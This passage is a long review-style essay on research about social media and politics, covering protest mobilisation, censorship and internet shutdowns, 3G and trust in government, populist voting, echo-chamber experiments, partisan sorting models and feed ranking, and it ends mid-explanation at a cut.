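The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that organising so fast has a drawback for movements. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, loudspeakers and food, and in the process built an organisation that could settle disputes, change tactics and negotiate. A movement that fills a square within days through social media can skip this work. It may draw just as large a crowd, but it has no agreed way to decide what to do next.

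Nepal's protest partly supports her account. A youth leader had promised that the marchers would not burn anything or even leave litter, but nobody could hold the crowds to that promise the next day. Mulmi describes the movement as leaderless and already divided. The Discord poll was an attempt to make a collective decision without an organisation, and it succeeded in filling one post for six months.

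The winning party, the RSP, predated the protest, so its victory doesn't necessarily contradict Tufekci. It had been the fourth-largest party in parliament since 2022, the year Shah became mayor. Young Nepalis could vote for a party that already had members, candidates and a well-known ally.

Protesters in Bangladesh had no such party. A student-led uprising drove out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, and some of its leaders founded the National Citizen Party the following year. The new party won few seats in the February 2026 general election. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, a long-established opposition party with a national organisation, won and formed the government. Italy's Five-Star Movement also fits this pattern, because it had several years to turn local online groups into a party before its success in 2013.

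Quick mobilisation can therefore bring down a government, but older organisations may be the ones that replace it. Three countries are too few to establish this, especially as the electoral rules differ and Hasina's own party could not stand in 2026. Some evidence also suggests that a movement can build lasting ties during the protests themselves. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) gave randomly chosen students in Hong Kong a paid reason to attend one march. A year later these students were more likely to march again, although their political beliefs had not changed. The researchers also varied how many students in each class received the offer, and the effect lasted mainly where many classmates had received it.

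### Censors, paid commenters and uninterested readers

A government that understands the threshold model can let people complain as long as it stops them from finding out who else would act. Chinese censors did roughly this in the early 2010s. For *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts opened accounts on many Chinese social media sites, submitted posts on randomly assigned subjects and checked which ones appeared. Censors mostly allowed criticism of the state and its leaders but tended to remove posts about events that could bring crowds together, even if the posts supported the government. To learn how the system worked, the researchers also set up their own site and had Chinese firms install the censorship software that other sites used.

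Tolerating complaints can even help the leadership learn which local officials people hate. But the experiment covers only posts that somebody was willing to submit, so it cannot measure what people were too frightened to write. The rules may well have tightened in the decade since.

The Chinese government also adds posts of its own. In a study published in 2017, King, Pan and Roberts used leaked emails from a district propaganda office to estimate that people working for the government write about 448 million social media comments a year. These commenters praise the country and change the subject, for example to national heroes, and seldom argue with critics. They often post in bursts when the authorities fear unrest, to draw readers' attention away from calls to protest.

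Many people do not look for uncensored news even when they can get it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to software that bypassed the state's filters. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites. The researchers then paid some students to answer quiz questions that they could answer by reading foreign news. These students kept reading it after the payments stopped, and came to trust their government less. It seems they had not wanted the news before because they did not know how valuable it was. They passed little of it on to their roommates.

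This weakens the case for the policy Clinton announced in 2010 of paying for software to get round censorship, since such software helps only people who want to use it. It also helps explain why censorship can be stable in China but backfired in Nepal. Chinese filters blocked newspapers that few students missed, while Nepal's ministers tried to block apps that people used every day.

### Shutdowns and surveillance

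Governments can shut down internet access when they can't control what people post. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest *Freedom on the Net* report from the American organisation Freedom House, describes two such shutdowns in Iran. In January 2026, protests over the economy spread from Tehran across the country, partly through social media. The authorities killed thousands of people (some estimates are as high as 30,000), imprisoned around 50,000 and cut nearly all internet access for 20 days. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, most Iranians lost access for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown in the 16 years of *Freedom on the Net*.

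It is hard to tell how well shutdowns work. Iranian protesters faced mass killing at the same time, so no one can separate the effect of losing the internet from the effect of the killings. In Bangladesh, Hasina's government cut connections during the 2024 uprising and fell anyway. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that Egypt's shutdown in January 2011 spread the protests, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves and gathered in their own neighbourhoods.

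A complete shutdown also stops banks, shops and officials from working, which used to limit how long a government could keep it up. Iran and Russia are now trying to avoid this disruption. By May 2026 Iranian companies were selling access to the global internet at five times the normal price, to customers who agreed to let the state monitor them. Russia has a register of services that should stay online while everything else is off. It includes VK, the network that helped Russians organise in 2011 and that Vesteinsson describes as now aligned with the state. The Russian system is still unreliable, since people reported that even listed sites failed during the restrictions around Victory Day in May 2026.

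Surveillance lets governments target individuals. If the police can identify the few early joiners on whom everyone else depends, they may be able to stop a protest with a handful of arrests. China has required users to register under their real names since at least 2012. A bill that Turkey's parliament passed in April 2026 would tie every social media account to a government identity system, officially to keep out children under 15. Democracies also watch protesters. In Minnesota, US federal agents extensively surveilled activists who were organising online against immigration raids.

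### Is the internet becoming less free?

Freedom House scores internet freedom in each country out of 100, using 21 questions about access, censorship and users' rights. In the year to May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries it assessed and improved in 8, and it reported a worldwide decline for the 16th year in a row. Iran's score fell most, and Georgia dropped from "free" to "partly free". Political freedom in general has been declining for longer, so the decline in internet freedom may partly reflect the same governments becoming more repressive in every way.

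The latest figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries. It chose the remaining 38 to represent different regions, types of government and methods of control, rather than at random. The proportion that got worse is therefore weak evidence about the countries left out, and a change in that proportion since last year could come from the selection alone. Comparing one country's score with its score a year earlier is more reliable, although the scores still depend on the raters' judgement.

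Internet freedom improved most in Bangladesh for the second year running, and the country had its first year without an internet shutdown since 2016. The Gambia, where Yahya Jammeh lost power almost ten years ago, had the second-largest improvement. In both countries the internet became freer after a repressive leader lost power. But Bangladesh's interim government banned Hasina's party from the election, and by May 2026 more than 280 journalists faced politically motivated charges, mostly because their coverage of the uprising seemed too favourable to her side. In December 2025, mobs burned down the offices of the two leading independent newspapers after online rumours that the papers favoured India.

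## Trust in government and support for populist parties

Uncensored news lowered the Beijing students' trust in their government, and the internet can have a similar effect in countries with a free press. Editors there also leave things out, sometimes to please an owner and sometimes because they think an opinion is unfit to publish. Someone with a smartphone can find what these editors omit, such as a leaked document about a minister's villa or a speech by a politician whom no television station invites.

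Trust in government may fall because people know more about how government behaves, because they believe false stories, or because they see more angry posts than before. Haidt and Rose-Stockwell argued in *The Dark Psychology of Social Networks* (2019) that the design of social media makes outrage contagious. These causes look the same in a survey, though only better knowledge is clearly good for democracy. Any of them could also help populist parties, which claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite.

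### Mobile internet in 116 countries

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, studied these effects in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. 3G, the third generation of mobile networks, was the first to let people browse freely and watch videos on a phone. Mobile broadband subscriptions worldwide rose from 4 per 100 people in 2007 to 70 in 2018. The economists combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions. They tested whether confidence in government fell more where coverage grew more, after accounting for income, unemployment and worldwide changes from year to year.

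It did. Going from no coverage to full coverage lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by 6.3 percentage points. In the average region, 3G reached another 39% of the population during the decade, so the typical effect was:

0.39 × 6.3 ≈ 2.5 points less confidence

Confidence in government averaged 51%, and it fell by 3.5 percentage points among rural residents. People also lost confidence in the courts and in the honesty of elections, and the share who thought their government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from an average of 77%. The combined effect across all four answers was about as large as that of a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment.

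Guriev and colleagues checked whether phone companies had expanded fastest where governments were already losing support. In regions where 3G coverage jumped by more than 50 percentage points in a single year, approval fell just after the jump and had not been falling before it. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but little of the web, did not reduce approval. 3G also did not make people less satisfied with their lives or less confident in the local police, whom they can judge from their own experience.

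As Manacorda and Tesei had done in Africa, the researchers also used lightning as an instrument for the spread of the network. The lightning estimates again showed a fall in approval, but the one for poorer countries was implausibly large, at more than twice the estimate based on timing alone. A message's *persuasion rate* is the share of people it convinces among those it reaches who did not already agree. The lightning estimate for poorer countries implies a rate of 115%, which is impossible unless people with phones passed what they learned on to people without them.

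Some people who did not use the internet still learned of political news published there. In March 2017 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny posted a film on YouTube about the corruption of Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev, and no Russian television channel mentioned it. Two weeks later, nearly 10% of Russians who had never used the internet had seen the film or heard about it. Medvedev's approval rating fell by 10 points within a month. Even so, it is safer to rely on the smaller worldwide estimate.

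### Exposing bad government or eroding trust in good government

3G lowered approval of the government only where the internet was uncensored. In countries that censored it heavily, 3G still brought people online, but their opinion of the government did not change. This suggests that approval fell because of what people read online, although people in such countries may also hesitate to criticise the government to an interviewer. Approval fell most where the government controlled newspapers and television but left the internet open.

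These patterns would appear whether people were learning the truth or believing rumours, since censors block both. To distinguish the two, Guriev and colleagues needed a measure of corruption that did not depend on public opinion, so they used an index based on how much space the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, gives to corruption in its country reports. They ranked 104 countries by this index and divided them into 13 groups of eight. In the least corrupt group (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), 3G raised approval of the government. In the other groups, it generally lowered approval, regardless of how corrupt the countries were.

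The researchers attribute this to what people believed beforehand. In a hypothetical case where voters think 30 in every 100 officials take bribes, online evidence that the true figure is 50 should lower their trust, and evidence that it is 10 should raise it. A Dane who reads about scandals abroad may also think better of Danish ministers. If social media simply made people angry with whoever was in power, approval should have fallen in Denmark too.

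However, this result depends on a few countries that differ from the rest in many ways besides corruption. It still holds when the group includes the next five countries, but adding the United States, the 14th least corrupt, reduces the effect to zero. Perhaps Americans discovered real faults in their government that they had overlooked, or perhaps posts on American social media were unusually hostile to it.

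People's reactions to particular scandals are more direct evidence. In regions without 3G, a rise of one standard deviation in the corruption index hardly changed the share of people who believed their government was clean. In regions with full coverage, the same rise reduced that share by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 21.5%. In April 2016 journalists published the Panama Papers, 11.5 million leaked documents about offshore companies. In countries with many such companies, people in regions with 3G were already more likely to think their government corrupt, and this difference grew after the leak, at least when the researchers excluded the poorest countries.

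3G helped expose real wrongdoing, but this may not account for the whole fall in trust. In the more corrupt half of countries, 3G made people think worse of their government even when the index recorded no corruption. Guriev and colleagues suggest that people found scandals online that the analysts had missed. False accusations would produce the same pattern, and the researchers had no data to test for them. If people's earlier beliefs and the new information had both been unbiased, good and bad surprises should have roughly cancelled out across the world. Since approval fell on average, either the old media had made governments look better than they were or the new media made them look worse.

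### Who gained votes in Europe

Guriev and colleagues also studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European countries between 2007 and 2018. Over a decade, 3G coverage in the average district rose from 37% to 90% of the population. They estimate that this reduced the vote share of the head of government's party by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 30%. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points, from an average of 13.6%, and left-wing populists gained 3.6 points, from an average of 6.5%. Green parties and other non-populist opposition parties gained nothing. Turnout fell by 2 points, so some of the shift came from people not voting, but populists also gained as a share of all registered voters.

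The exposure of corruption cannot fully explain why populist opposition parties gained from 3G, because any opposition party could have benefited from it. The researchers suggest that simple messages blaming the elite suit short posts, and that populists gain more than others from bypassing journalists to reach voters. But when populists were in government, 3G reduced their vote share too.

*Let's Not Bring Back The Gatekeepers* describes the evidence that social media help populists as mainly a "suspicious correlation" in time. The European study is stronger than that because it compares districts within the same years, but it is still weaker than the evidence on trust. Lightning did not predict how fast 3G spread in Europe, so the researchers had to rely on when each district got coverage, and populism may have been growing in the districts connected later for other reasons. The results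 on trust also do not fully match the voting results, since in Europe 3G lowered approval of the government only among rural residents.

Brazil's 2018 presidential election shows how voters could be misled online. Brazilian law allots free television time according to a party's size, so the right-wing populist Jair Bolsonaro got almost none and campaigned mostly on WhatsApp. Many Brazilians had cheap phone plans that included free WhatsApp but not the wider web, so they could not open the sites that checked the false stories in their chat groups. Bolsonaro won an average of 63% of the vote in areas where 3G coverage exceeded 50%, compared with 41% where it was below 10%. This is only a correlation, and richer regions probably had both better coverage and more Bolsonaro voters.

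### Twitter and Donald Trump

In the United States, Twitter seems to have reduced the vote for a populist candidate. *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) relies on an accident in Twitter's early history. Twitter became popular after a promotion at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas, in March 2007. Counties where more of the festival's followers joined Twitter that month gained a lasting lead in Twitter use over counties whose followers had joined earlier. The number who joined that month was unrelated to how a county had voted in elections from 1924 until Twitter's launch.

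Fujiwara and colleagues estimate that 10% more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's share of the vote by 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. That is small, but if those votes went to his opponent, the margin would shift by 0.4 points, more than the roughly 0.2 points by which Trump won Michigan in 2016. Twitter had no clear effect on votes for Republican candidates for Congress or on earlier presidential elections.

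According to survey data, the voters who changed sides were mostly independents and moderates. The content they saw is a likely reason. The researchers analysed more than 460 million tweets mentioning presidential candidates and found that those about Trump were 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican. Trump's own tweets provoked many of the hostile tweets and may also have put moderates off.

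Twitter reduced Trump's vote, while 3G helped populists in Europe. This is probably because 3G opened up the whole internet, while Twitter was a single network used by about a fifth of American adults, who were younger, better educated and further to the left than the country as a whole. The European pattern of voters turning against whoever governs could explain Twitter's effect in 2020, when Trump was president, but not in 2016, when the Democrats held the presidency and Twitter also reduced his vote. Twitter's effect may have changed since Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and a later experiment found that its ranked feed moved users' views to the right.

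### Did social media create populist opinions or reveal them?

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks that most explanations of populism exaggerate how easily people are manipulated. His essay *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (Public Seminar, 2025) argues that social media matter mainly because they removed the editors and producers who used to decide which views reached a large audience. These gatekeepers were richer and better educated than the public, and more liberal on immigration, crime and relations between the sexes. Williams cites Laurenz Guenther's finding that, on such issues, the average European voter differs from the average member of parliament as much as conservative members differ from socialist ones.

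On this account, many people held populist views long before they used social media, but rarely heard them from anyone respectable. Once anybody could publish, audiences and ambitious politicians discovered how popular these views were, and expressing them came to seem normal. Williams makes a similar argument about conspiracy theories, citing research by Joe Uscinski and others suggesting that belief in them has not become more common. Williams accepts that ranking algorithms make popular content worse, but blames the audience's own tastes much more.

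Williams does not welcome the result, and concludes that "perhaps democracy can't survive too much democracy." The gatekeepers had their own biases, but they also excluded bigots and cranks, and Williams considers the populist right dangerous, especially in the United States.

The European results fit part of this argument. Populist parties gained votes from the spread of 3G, while the Greens, whose views were already common among educated elites, did not. But left-wing populists gained more than right-wing ones in proportion to their usual vote, which a gap between elite and public opinion on immigration and crime does not explain. Populists in government also lost votes, which suggests that many people were voting against whoever held power rather than responding to hearing opinions they had always held.

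The Twitter study is a bigger problem for Williams, because it suggests that Twitter changed how moderates voted. Twitter's users were also far from representative of Americans, so opinions that seemed popular there were not necessarily popular nationally.

Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, calls platforms a "distorted social mirror" for this reason. He trained language models to predict from a post's wording how much attention it would get, after accounting for audience size and posting time. On X, posts that insulted people or attacked their identity tended to be shared more, while respectful or nuanced posts tended to be shared less. On Mastodon, a smaller network without a central ranking algorithm, users more often shared posts that contained reasoning or compassion. A politician who judged what the public wanted by what was shared on X would therefore see more demand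 for hostility than one who relied on Mastodon. However, the two networks attract different kinds of people, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from their design.

### Haidt on fear inside institutions

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames the platforms much more than Williams does. In *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid* (2022), he argues that social media were fairly harmless until 2009, when Facebook added the "Like" button and Twitter the "Retweet" button. Facebook then began to show people the posts most likely to get a reaction, and by 2012 its users could share a post from their phones with one tap. After these changes, an attack on a stranger could reach thousands of people within hours.

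Haidt does not claim that this made most people nastier. He cites Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, who found that a small number of aggressive people can dominate online discussion because others leave. A survey of 8,000 Americans in 2017 and 2018 found that the most politically active users came from the political extremes. Of the 8% of Americans furthest to the left, 70% had shared political content in the past year, as had 56% of the 6% furthest to the right.

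Haidt argues that fear damages institutions. Professors and journalists who might lose their jobs over one sentence stop criticising bad ideas, especially those of their own side. Universities, newspapers and parties need such criticism to correct their mistakes. Without it they make worse decisions, even though their members are as clever as before, which Haidt calls "structural stupidity".

One of Haidt's examples is David Shor, a Democratic analyst who in 2020 tweeted a study suggesting that violent protests in the 1960s had cost the party votes. Other users accused him of "anti-Blackness", and his employer soon dismissed him but denied that the tweet was the reason. If Haidt is right, people who trust such institutions less may be responding sensibly to a real decline that social media helped to cause.

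Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied by citing a study of 12 countries in which polarisation had risen in some before Facebook existed and fallen in others as its use spread. Haidt answered in *Yes, Social Media Really Is Undermining Democracy* that the study fitted straight lines to several decades of data, which would hide a sudden change in the early 2010s. When he asked Matthew Gentzkow, who co-wrote the study, to look for such a change, Gentzkow said there was too little data after 2010. The lack of data weakens Meta's objection but leaves Haidt without evidence of a sudden change.

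The 3G study provides an indirect test. If the new buttons had made social media much more harmful, 3G should have damaged trust more after 2012 than before. Guriev and colleagues found that its effect stayed about the same from 2008 to 2017. This is some evidence against Haidt's argument, but it isn't decisive, because his argument is about American institutions and the study measured approval of governments around the world.

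Both Haidt and Williams rely heavily on examples and on the order of events. To test Williams's account, researchers could interview the same people before and after they join a social network. If he is right, what they say in public and how they vote should change more than their private views on subjects such as immigration. Haidt needs evidence about organisations, such as whether universities whose staff joined Twitter early became more afraid of disagreement, and made worse decisions, than similar universities whose staff joined later. Paying individuals to leave a platform would not test his claim, because a professor who has quit Twitter can still lose a job over what other people post there.

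## Whether people hear only their own side

In 2001 Sunstein feared that people who could customise their news would stop seeing opinions they disliked. The result is now often called an *echo chamber*, a setting where people hear mostly views they already hold. A *filter bubble*, a phrase from the activist Eli Pariser's 2011 book, is an echo chamber that software creates by guessing what each user wants to see.

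Discussions of echo chambers often treat three claims as one: that people choose sources that agree with them, that platforms show them even more of the same, and that hearing one side makes people more extreme or more hostile. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a conservative could read only printed conservative newspapers and still like her liberal neighbours as much as before.

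### How separate the audiences are

In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) adapted an index from research on racial segregation to measure what Americans chose to read. For each news source, they calculated the conservative share of its audience, leaving out people who called themselves middle of the road. A reader's *conservative exposure* is the average of that share across the sources she uses. The *isolation index* is the average conservative exposure of conservatives minus that of liberals. It is 100 points if the two groups never use the same source, and zero if both use the same sources equally.

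Suppose 100 conservatives and 100 liberals each read one of two news sites. Site A attracts 60 of the conservatives and 40 of the liberals, and the rest read site B. Site A's audience is then 60% conservative, and site B's is 40% conservative.

conservatives' exposure = 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

liberals' exposure = 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%

isolation index = 52 − 48 = 4 points

The index can therefore be low even when people noticeably prefer their own side's sites. If 80 people in each group chose their own side's site, the index would be 36.

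For American news websites in 2009, conservatives' exposure was 60.6% and liberals' was 53.1%, so the index was 7.5 points. In the two-site example, that would mean about 64 people in each hundred choosing their own side's site. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011) later published these figures for comparison:

| Where people get news or meet others | Isolation index (points) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
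| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Magazines | 4.7 |
| Local newspapers | 4.8 |
| News websites | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Voluntary associations | 14.5 |
| Workplace | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| People they trust | 30.3 |
| People they discuss politics with | 39.4 |

News websites had a low index because most readers went to a few large sites with mixed audiences. People who visited more extreme sites tended to read a lot of news elsewhere. For example, visitors to the site of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the *New York Times*. The researchers also found no sign that online segregation had grown since 2004.

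The figures for personal contacts are less reliable. Most of them come from a survey that asked how many people respondents knew who were *strongly* liberal or conservative, which leaves out acquaintances with mild or unspoken views. When Gentzkow and Shapiro also counted acquaintances as exposed to one another, the workplace figure fell to between 9 and 10 points, not far above news websites, while the family figure stayed at about 24. We can be fairly confident that Americans' families were more politically uniform than their online news in 2009, but less confident that their colleagues were.

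### What Facebook users see

Social media later became a major source of news, and its users choose friends and groups as well as publications. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used Facebook's estimates of users' political leanings to study what American adults saw there in mid-2020. The typical user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their posts from their own side. However, only about 7% of what the typical user saw was about politics.

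Political news was more divided. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón and colleagues, 2023) analysed data on 208 million American users. It compared the news people could have seen, given whom they followed, with what the feed showed them and what they then reacted to. Segregation was high in the news people could have seen, higher in what the feed showed them, and highest in what they reacted to. Conservatives also had a large set of news sources almost to themselves, with no liberal equivalent.

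Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, disputes in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the feed's ranking created a filter bubble. When González-Bailón and colleagues group stories by website, segregation is higher in what the feed showed than in what was available, but it is about the same when they examine each story separately. Grouping can mislead because a site such as YouTube has a mixed audience overall, even if liberals watch one video and conservatives another.

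Messing's argument implies that the ranking of political news is largely not to blame for dividing audiences. But it also makes those audiences look more separate than before, because segregation was much higher by story than by website at every step. Gentzkow and Shapiro counted visits to whole sites, so they probably underestimated how far apart readers were. They had checked for this by looking at the day of the Virginia Tech shootings in 2007 and at the 2008 election, when most people presumably read about the same event, and found that the index was no higher than usual. On an ordinary day, though, liberals and conservatives may read different stories on the same site.

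It is also hard to separate users' choices from the platform's. Facebook (2015) announced that its feed only slightly increased how much of what people saw matched their views, and that most users had friends with opposing views. Messing, who worked on the study behind that announcement, now accepts that it overlooked Facebook's role in recommending those friends. If Facebook steers users towards like-minded people, their feeds may be one-sided even with neutral ranking.

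People's neighbourhoods may be no more politically mixed than the accounts they follow online. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (Brown, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) matched nearly a million Twitter users to public voter records and compared the accounts each user followed with their 1,000 nearest voters. For the typical Democrat, 71% of neighbours and 66% of followed accounts were Democrats. For the typical Republican, 57% of neighbours and 51% of followed accounts were Republicans. The main exception was Republicans over 60, who had a larger share of Republicans among the accounts they followed than among their neighbours.

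The differences are only five or six points, and the comparison treats a neighbour and a followed account as equal sources of contact, although most people have never spoken to most of their 1,000 nearest neighbours. The typical figures also hide the extremes, since about a tenth of users followed accounts overwhelmingly from their own party. Most people don't live in an echo chamber online, and those who do may well live in one offline too.

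### Paying people to hear the other side

In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues tested whether hearing the other side makes people more moderate, as it should if one-sided news makes them more extreme. They recruited about 1,650 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and campaign groups on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative on policy. The estimated shift ranges from about 0.1 standard deviations for everyone assigned to follow it to about 0.6 for those who paid full attention. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

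*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports a more encouraging result. In early 2018, Ro'ee Levy recruited more than 37,000 American Facebook users and offered random groups subscriptions to four liberal or four conservative news outlets. About two months later, people offered outlets from the opposing side disliked the opposing party slightly less than people offered outlets from their own. The difference was about 0.03 standard deviations, or less than one point in the gap between their thermometer ratings of the two parties. The subscriptions did not measurably change policy opinions. Facebook also showed people fewer posts from the opposing outlets they had subscribed to than from those on their own side, so its ranking may narrow what some users see even if Messing is right about political news as a whole.

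The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because Bail's main result concerns issue polarisation and Levy's concerns affective polarisation. Someone can become more conservative while disliking liberals a little less. The results on opinions do differ, since opinions moved among Bail's Republicans but not among Levy's participants. What people read probably explains much of this difference. Bail's participants received 24 messages a day from politicians and campaigners, who write to rally their own supporters and could easily irritate an opponent. Levy's participants chose which of the offered outlets to follow and saw ordinary news mixed in with their friends' posts. Chance may also have played a part, since Bail's result rests on a few hundred Republicans. Levy's experiment is the better guide to what would happen if people added a newspaper from the other side to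 their feed.

### Removing posts from one's own side

Nyhan and colleagues tried the reverse, in a project where Meta's staff took part but could not block publication. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, Facebook showed a random half of 23,377 volunteers less content from like-minded sources. The share of such posts was 36.2% in this group and 53.7% in the other, or 92 posts on a typical day instead of 143. This group also saw slightly less abuse and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread false stories.

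Their attitudes did not measurably change on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (s.d.) of zero, and the researchers confidently ruled out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on all of them.

Participants' political reading changed less than these numbers suggest. If 7% of the 51 missing posts were political, as for the typical user, each participant lost only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Neutral sources filled more of the gap than opposing sources, whose share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. That may be why the result differs from that of Levy's study, in which participants added news from the other side. When participants saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than before to comment on it or share it.

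The experiment is strong evidence that platforms cannot cure polarisation by showing people fewer posts from their own side for a few months. It is weaker evidence on whether such posts helped to cause polarisation, because the volunteers had already spent years on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues did not test the effect of showing people more of these posts, for ethical reasons.

### Following political creators in 2024

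A later experiment did add one-sided content, and it changed people's minds. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged some participants to follow five progressive creators (people who make videos for their own followers). Some mostly discussed politics, while others made videos on subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally brought up a policy issue. A placebo group got creators who avoided politics, and a control group got none. The most effective encouragement was a fortnightly quiz that paid $20 for correct answers about the creators' non-political videos.

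Quiz participants watched 11 to 15 videos per creator on average. Around election time, those following progressive creators held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than the placebo group. They also liked the Democratic Party more and the Republican Party less. In January, their donation choices still favoured liberal over conservative causes by around 10 percentage points more than the placebo group's did. All the creators, even the non-political ones, made their followers better informed about politics, but none had a detectable effect on turnout, protest or other civic participation.

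Part of the 0.1 s.d. difference arises because the placebo group became more conservative. The quizzes increased participants' total time on social media by about 10%, and the researchers suspect that this exposed them to more of the conservative content that was popular that autumn. The control group had no extra reason to go online, so comparing against it avoids this problem, and the donation result also holds in that comparison.

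The effects seemed larger among people who would normally disagree with progressive content, the opposite of what Bail found. Trust is a plausible reason. Participants rated the mostly non-political creators as more trustworthy and informative than the political ones, and these creators shifted opinions about as much with far fewer political videos. A Republican may listen to a cook she has watched for weeks but dismiss the same point from a Democratic senator. This kind of persuasion can move people in either direction and doesn't require an echo chamber.

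### How more mixing could divide people

In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*, Törnberg (2022) argues that digital media polarise people by bringing them into contact with others outside their local circle, rather than by isolating them as the echo chamber theory holds. In a town without the internet, people who disagree about taxes may go to the same church or support the same football club. Each dispute divides the town differently, so opponents on one issue may be allies on another. Affective polarisation grows through what political scientists call *sorting*, in which these divisions line up so that party, religion and taste in cars all split people the same way.

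His computer model shows how sorting could arise even if every conversation makes two people more alike. Each simulated person belongs permanently to one of two parties and starts with random opinions on several unrelated subjects. The program picks a person and one of their neighbours, strongly favouring neighbours who are similar in party and opinions, and the person copies one opinion on which the two differ. The program repeats this thousands of times. To represent digital media, it replaces some of the neighbours it can choose from with strangers from anywhere in the population.

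Komuro (2025), in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics*, writes these rules as equations and applies them to five opinions:

similarity = (2 if the party is the same + number of shared opinions) ÷ 7

In the model, the chance that one person copies an opinion from another is proportional to their similarity raised to the power of 32. Sharing a party counts for two of the seven points of similarity, and each shared opinion counts for one. Suppose Maria has two neighbours. One supports the other party but shares four of her opinions, so their similarity is 4/7. The other supports her party but shares only one opinion, which gives 3/7. Maria will almost certainly copy the neighbour from the other party, who is about 10,000 times as likely to be chosen, since (4/3)³² ≈ 10,000. Online, she then meets a stranger who supports her party and shares four of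 her opinions, a similarity of 6/7. She is now over 400,000 times as likely to copy the stranger as the neighbour from the other party.

Törnberg measures sorting as the average share of opinions that two members of the same party have in common, minus the average for two people from different parties. The measure is 1 if each party is uniform and the two share no opinions, and about 0 if party is unrelated to opinion. Walsh (2022), in *Who is My Neighbor?*, ran Törnberg's code and found very little sorting when all influence was local, but a lot when strangers replaced half or all of the neighbours.

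This effect depends largely on the power of 32, which makes people in the model ignore almost everyone except their closest match. Below a certain strength of preference for similar people, contact with strangers does not have this effect. Nobody has established that real people are so selective. *Dynamics of Affective Polarization* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, 2024) uses a different model, in which people are drawn to their own group and repelled by the other, and also finds that more connections between parties can make polarisation easier.

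The experiments do not test Törnberg's mechanism well. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2023) sees some support for it in Bail's results. But the Republicans in Bail's study seem to have reacted against their opponents, whereas people in the model only copy others, mostly allies. Interviewed in *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to "Maelstrom" of Societal Division* (Hendrix, 2022), Törnberg accepted that some forums, such as the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, are echo chambers. He also doubted that anyone could prove whether social media cause polarisation, since we cannot observe the same society without them.

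His mechanism can still be tested. If it is right, residents' party should predict their other opinions and tastes better after a network reaches their town. If a rollout study found no such change, or if people proved much less selective about whom they copy than the model requires, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

*The Rise of Affective Polarization* uses American data from 1952 to 2020 and estimates that the sorting of attitudes by party explains 53–63% of the rise in affective polarisation since 1980. Sorting by demographic group explains at most 2.5%, which does not fit the idea that more and more social identities are merging with party. Attitudes have been sorting by party since 1972, so social media cannot have started the process, though they may have sped it up.

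## How feeds rank posts and what re-ranking changes

Social media may have sped up this sorting through the order they show posts in. Early networks mostly had a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Large platforms now mostly use *engagement ranking*, in which a program estimates how likely each user is to click on, like, reply to or linger over each post, and shows the posts with the highest estimates first. If this order makes people more hostile, a company could change it for all its users at once, without persuading anyone to read or write different things.

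### Three ways to order the same posts

When Dana, a Democrat, opens her app, the platform collects candidate posts from accounts she follows and from strangers. A program trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that she will take each of several actions on each post. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. The company chooses the weights. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a repost counted twice as much as a like, and a reply 27 times as much. Using only those three actions:

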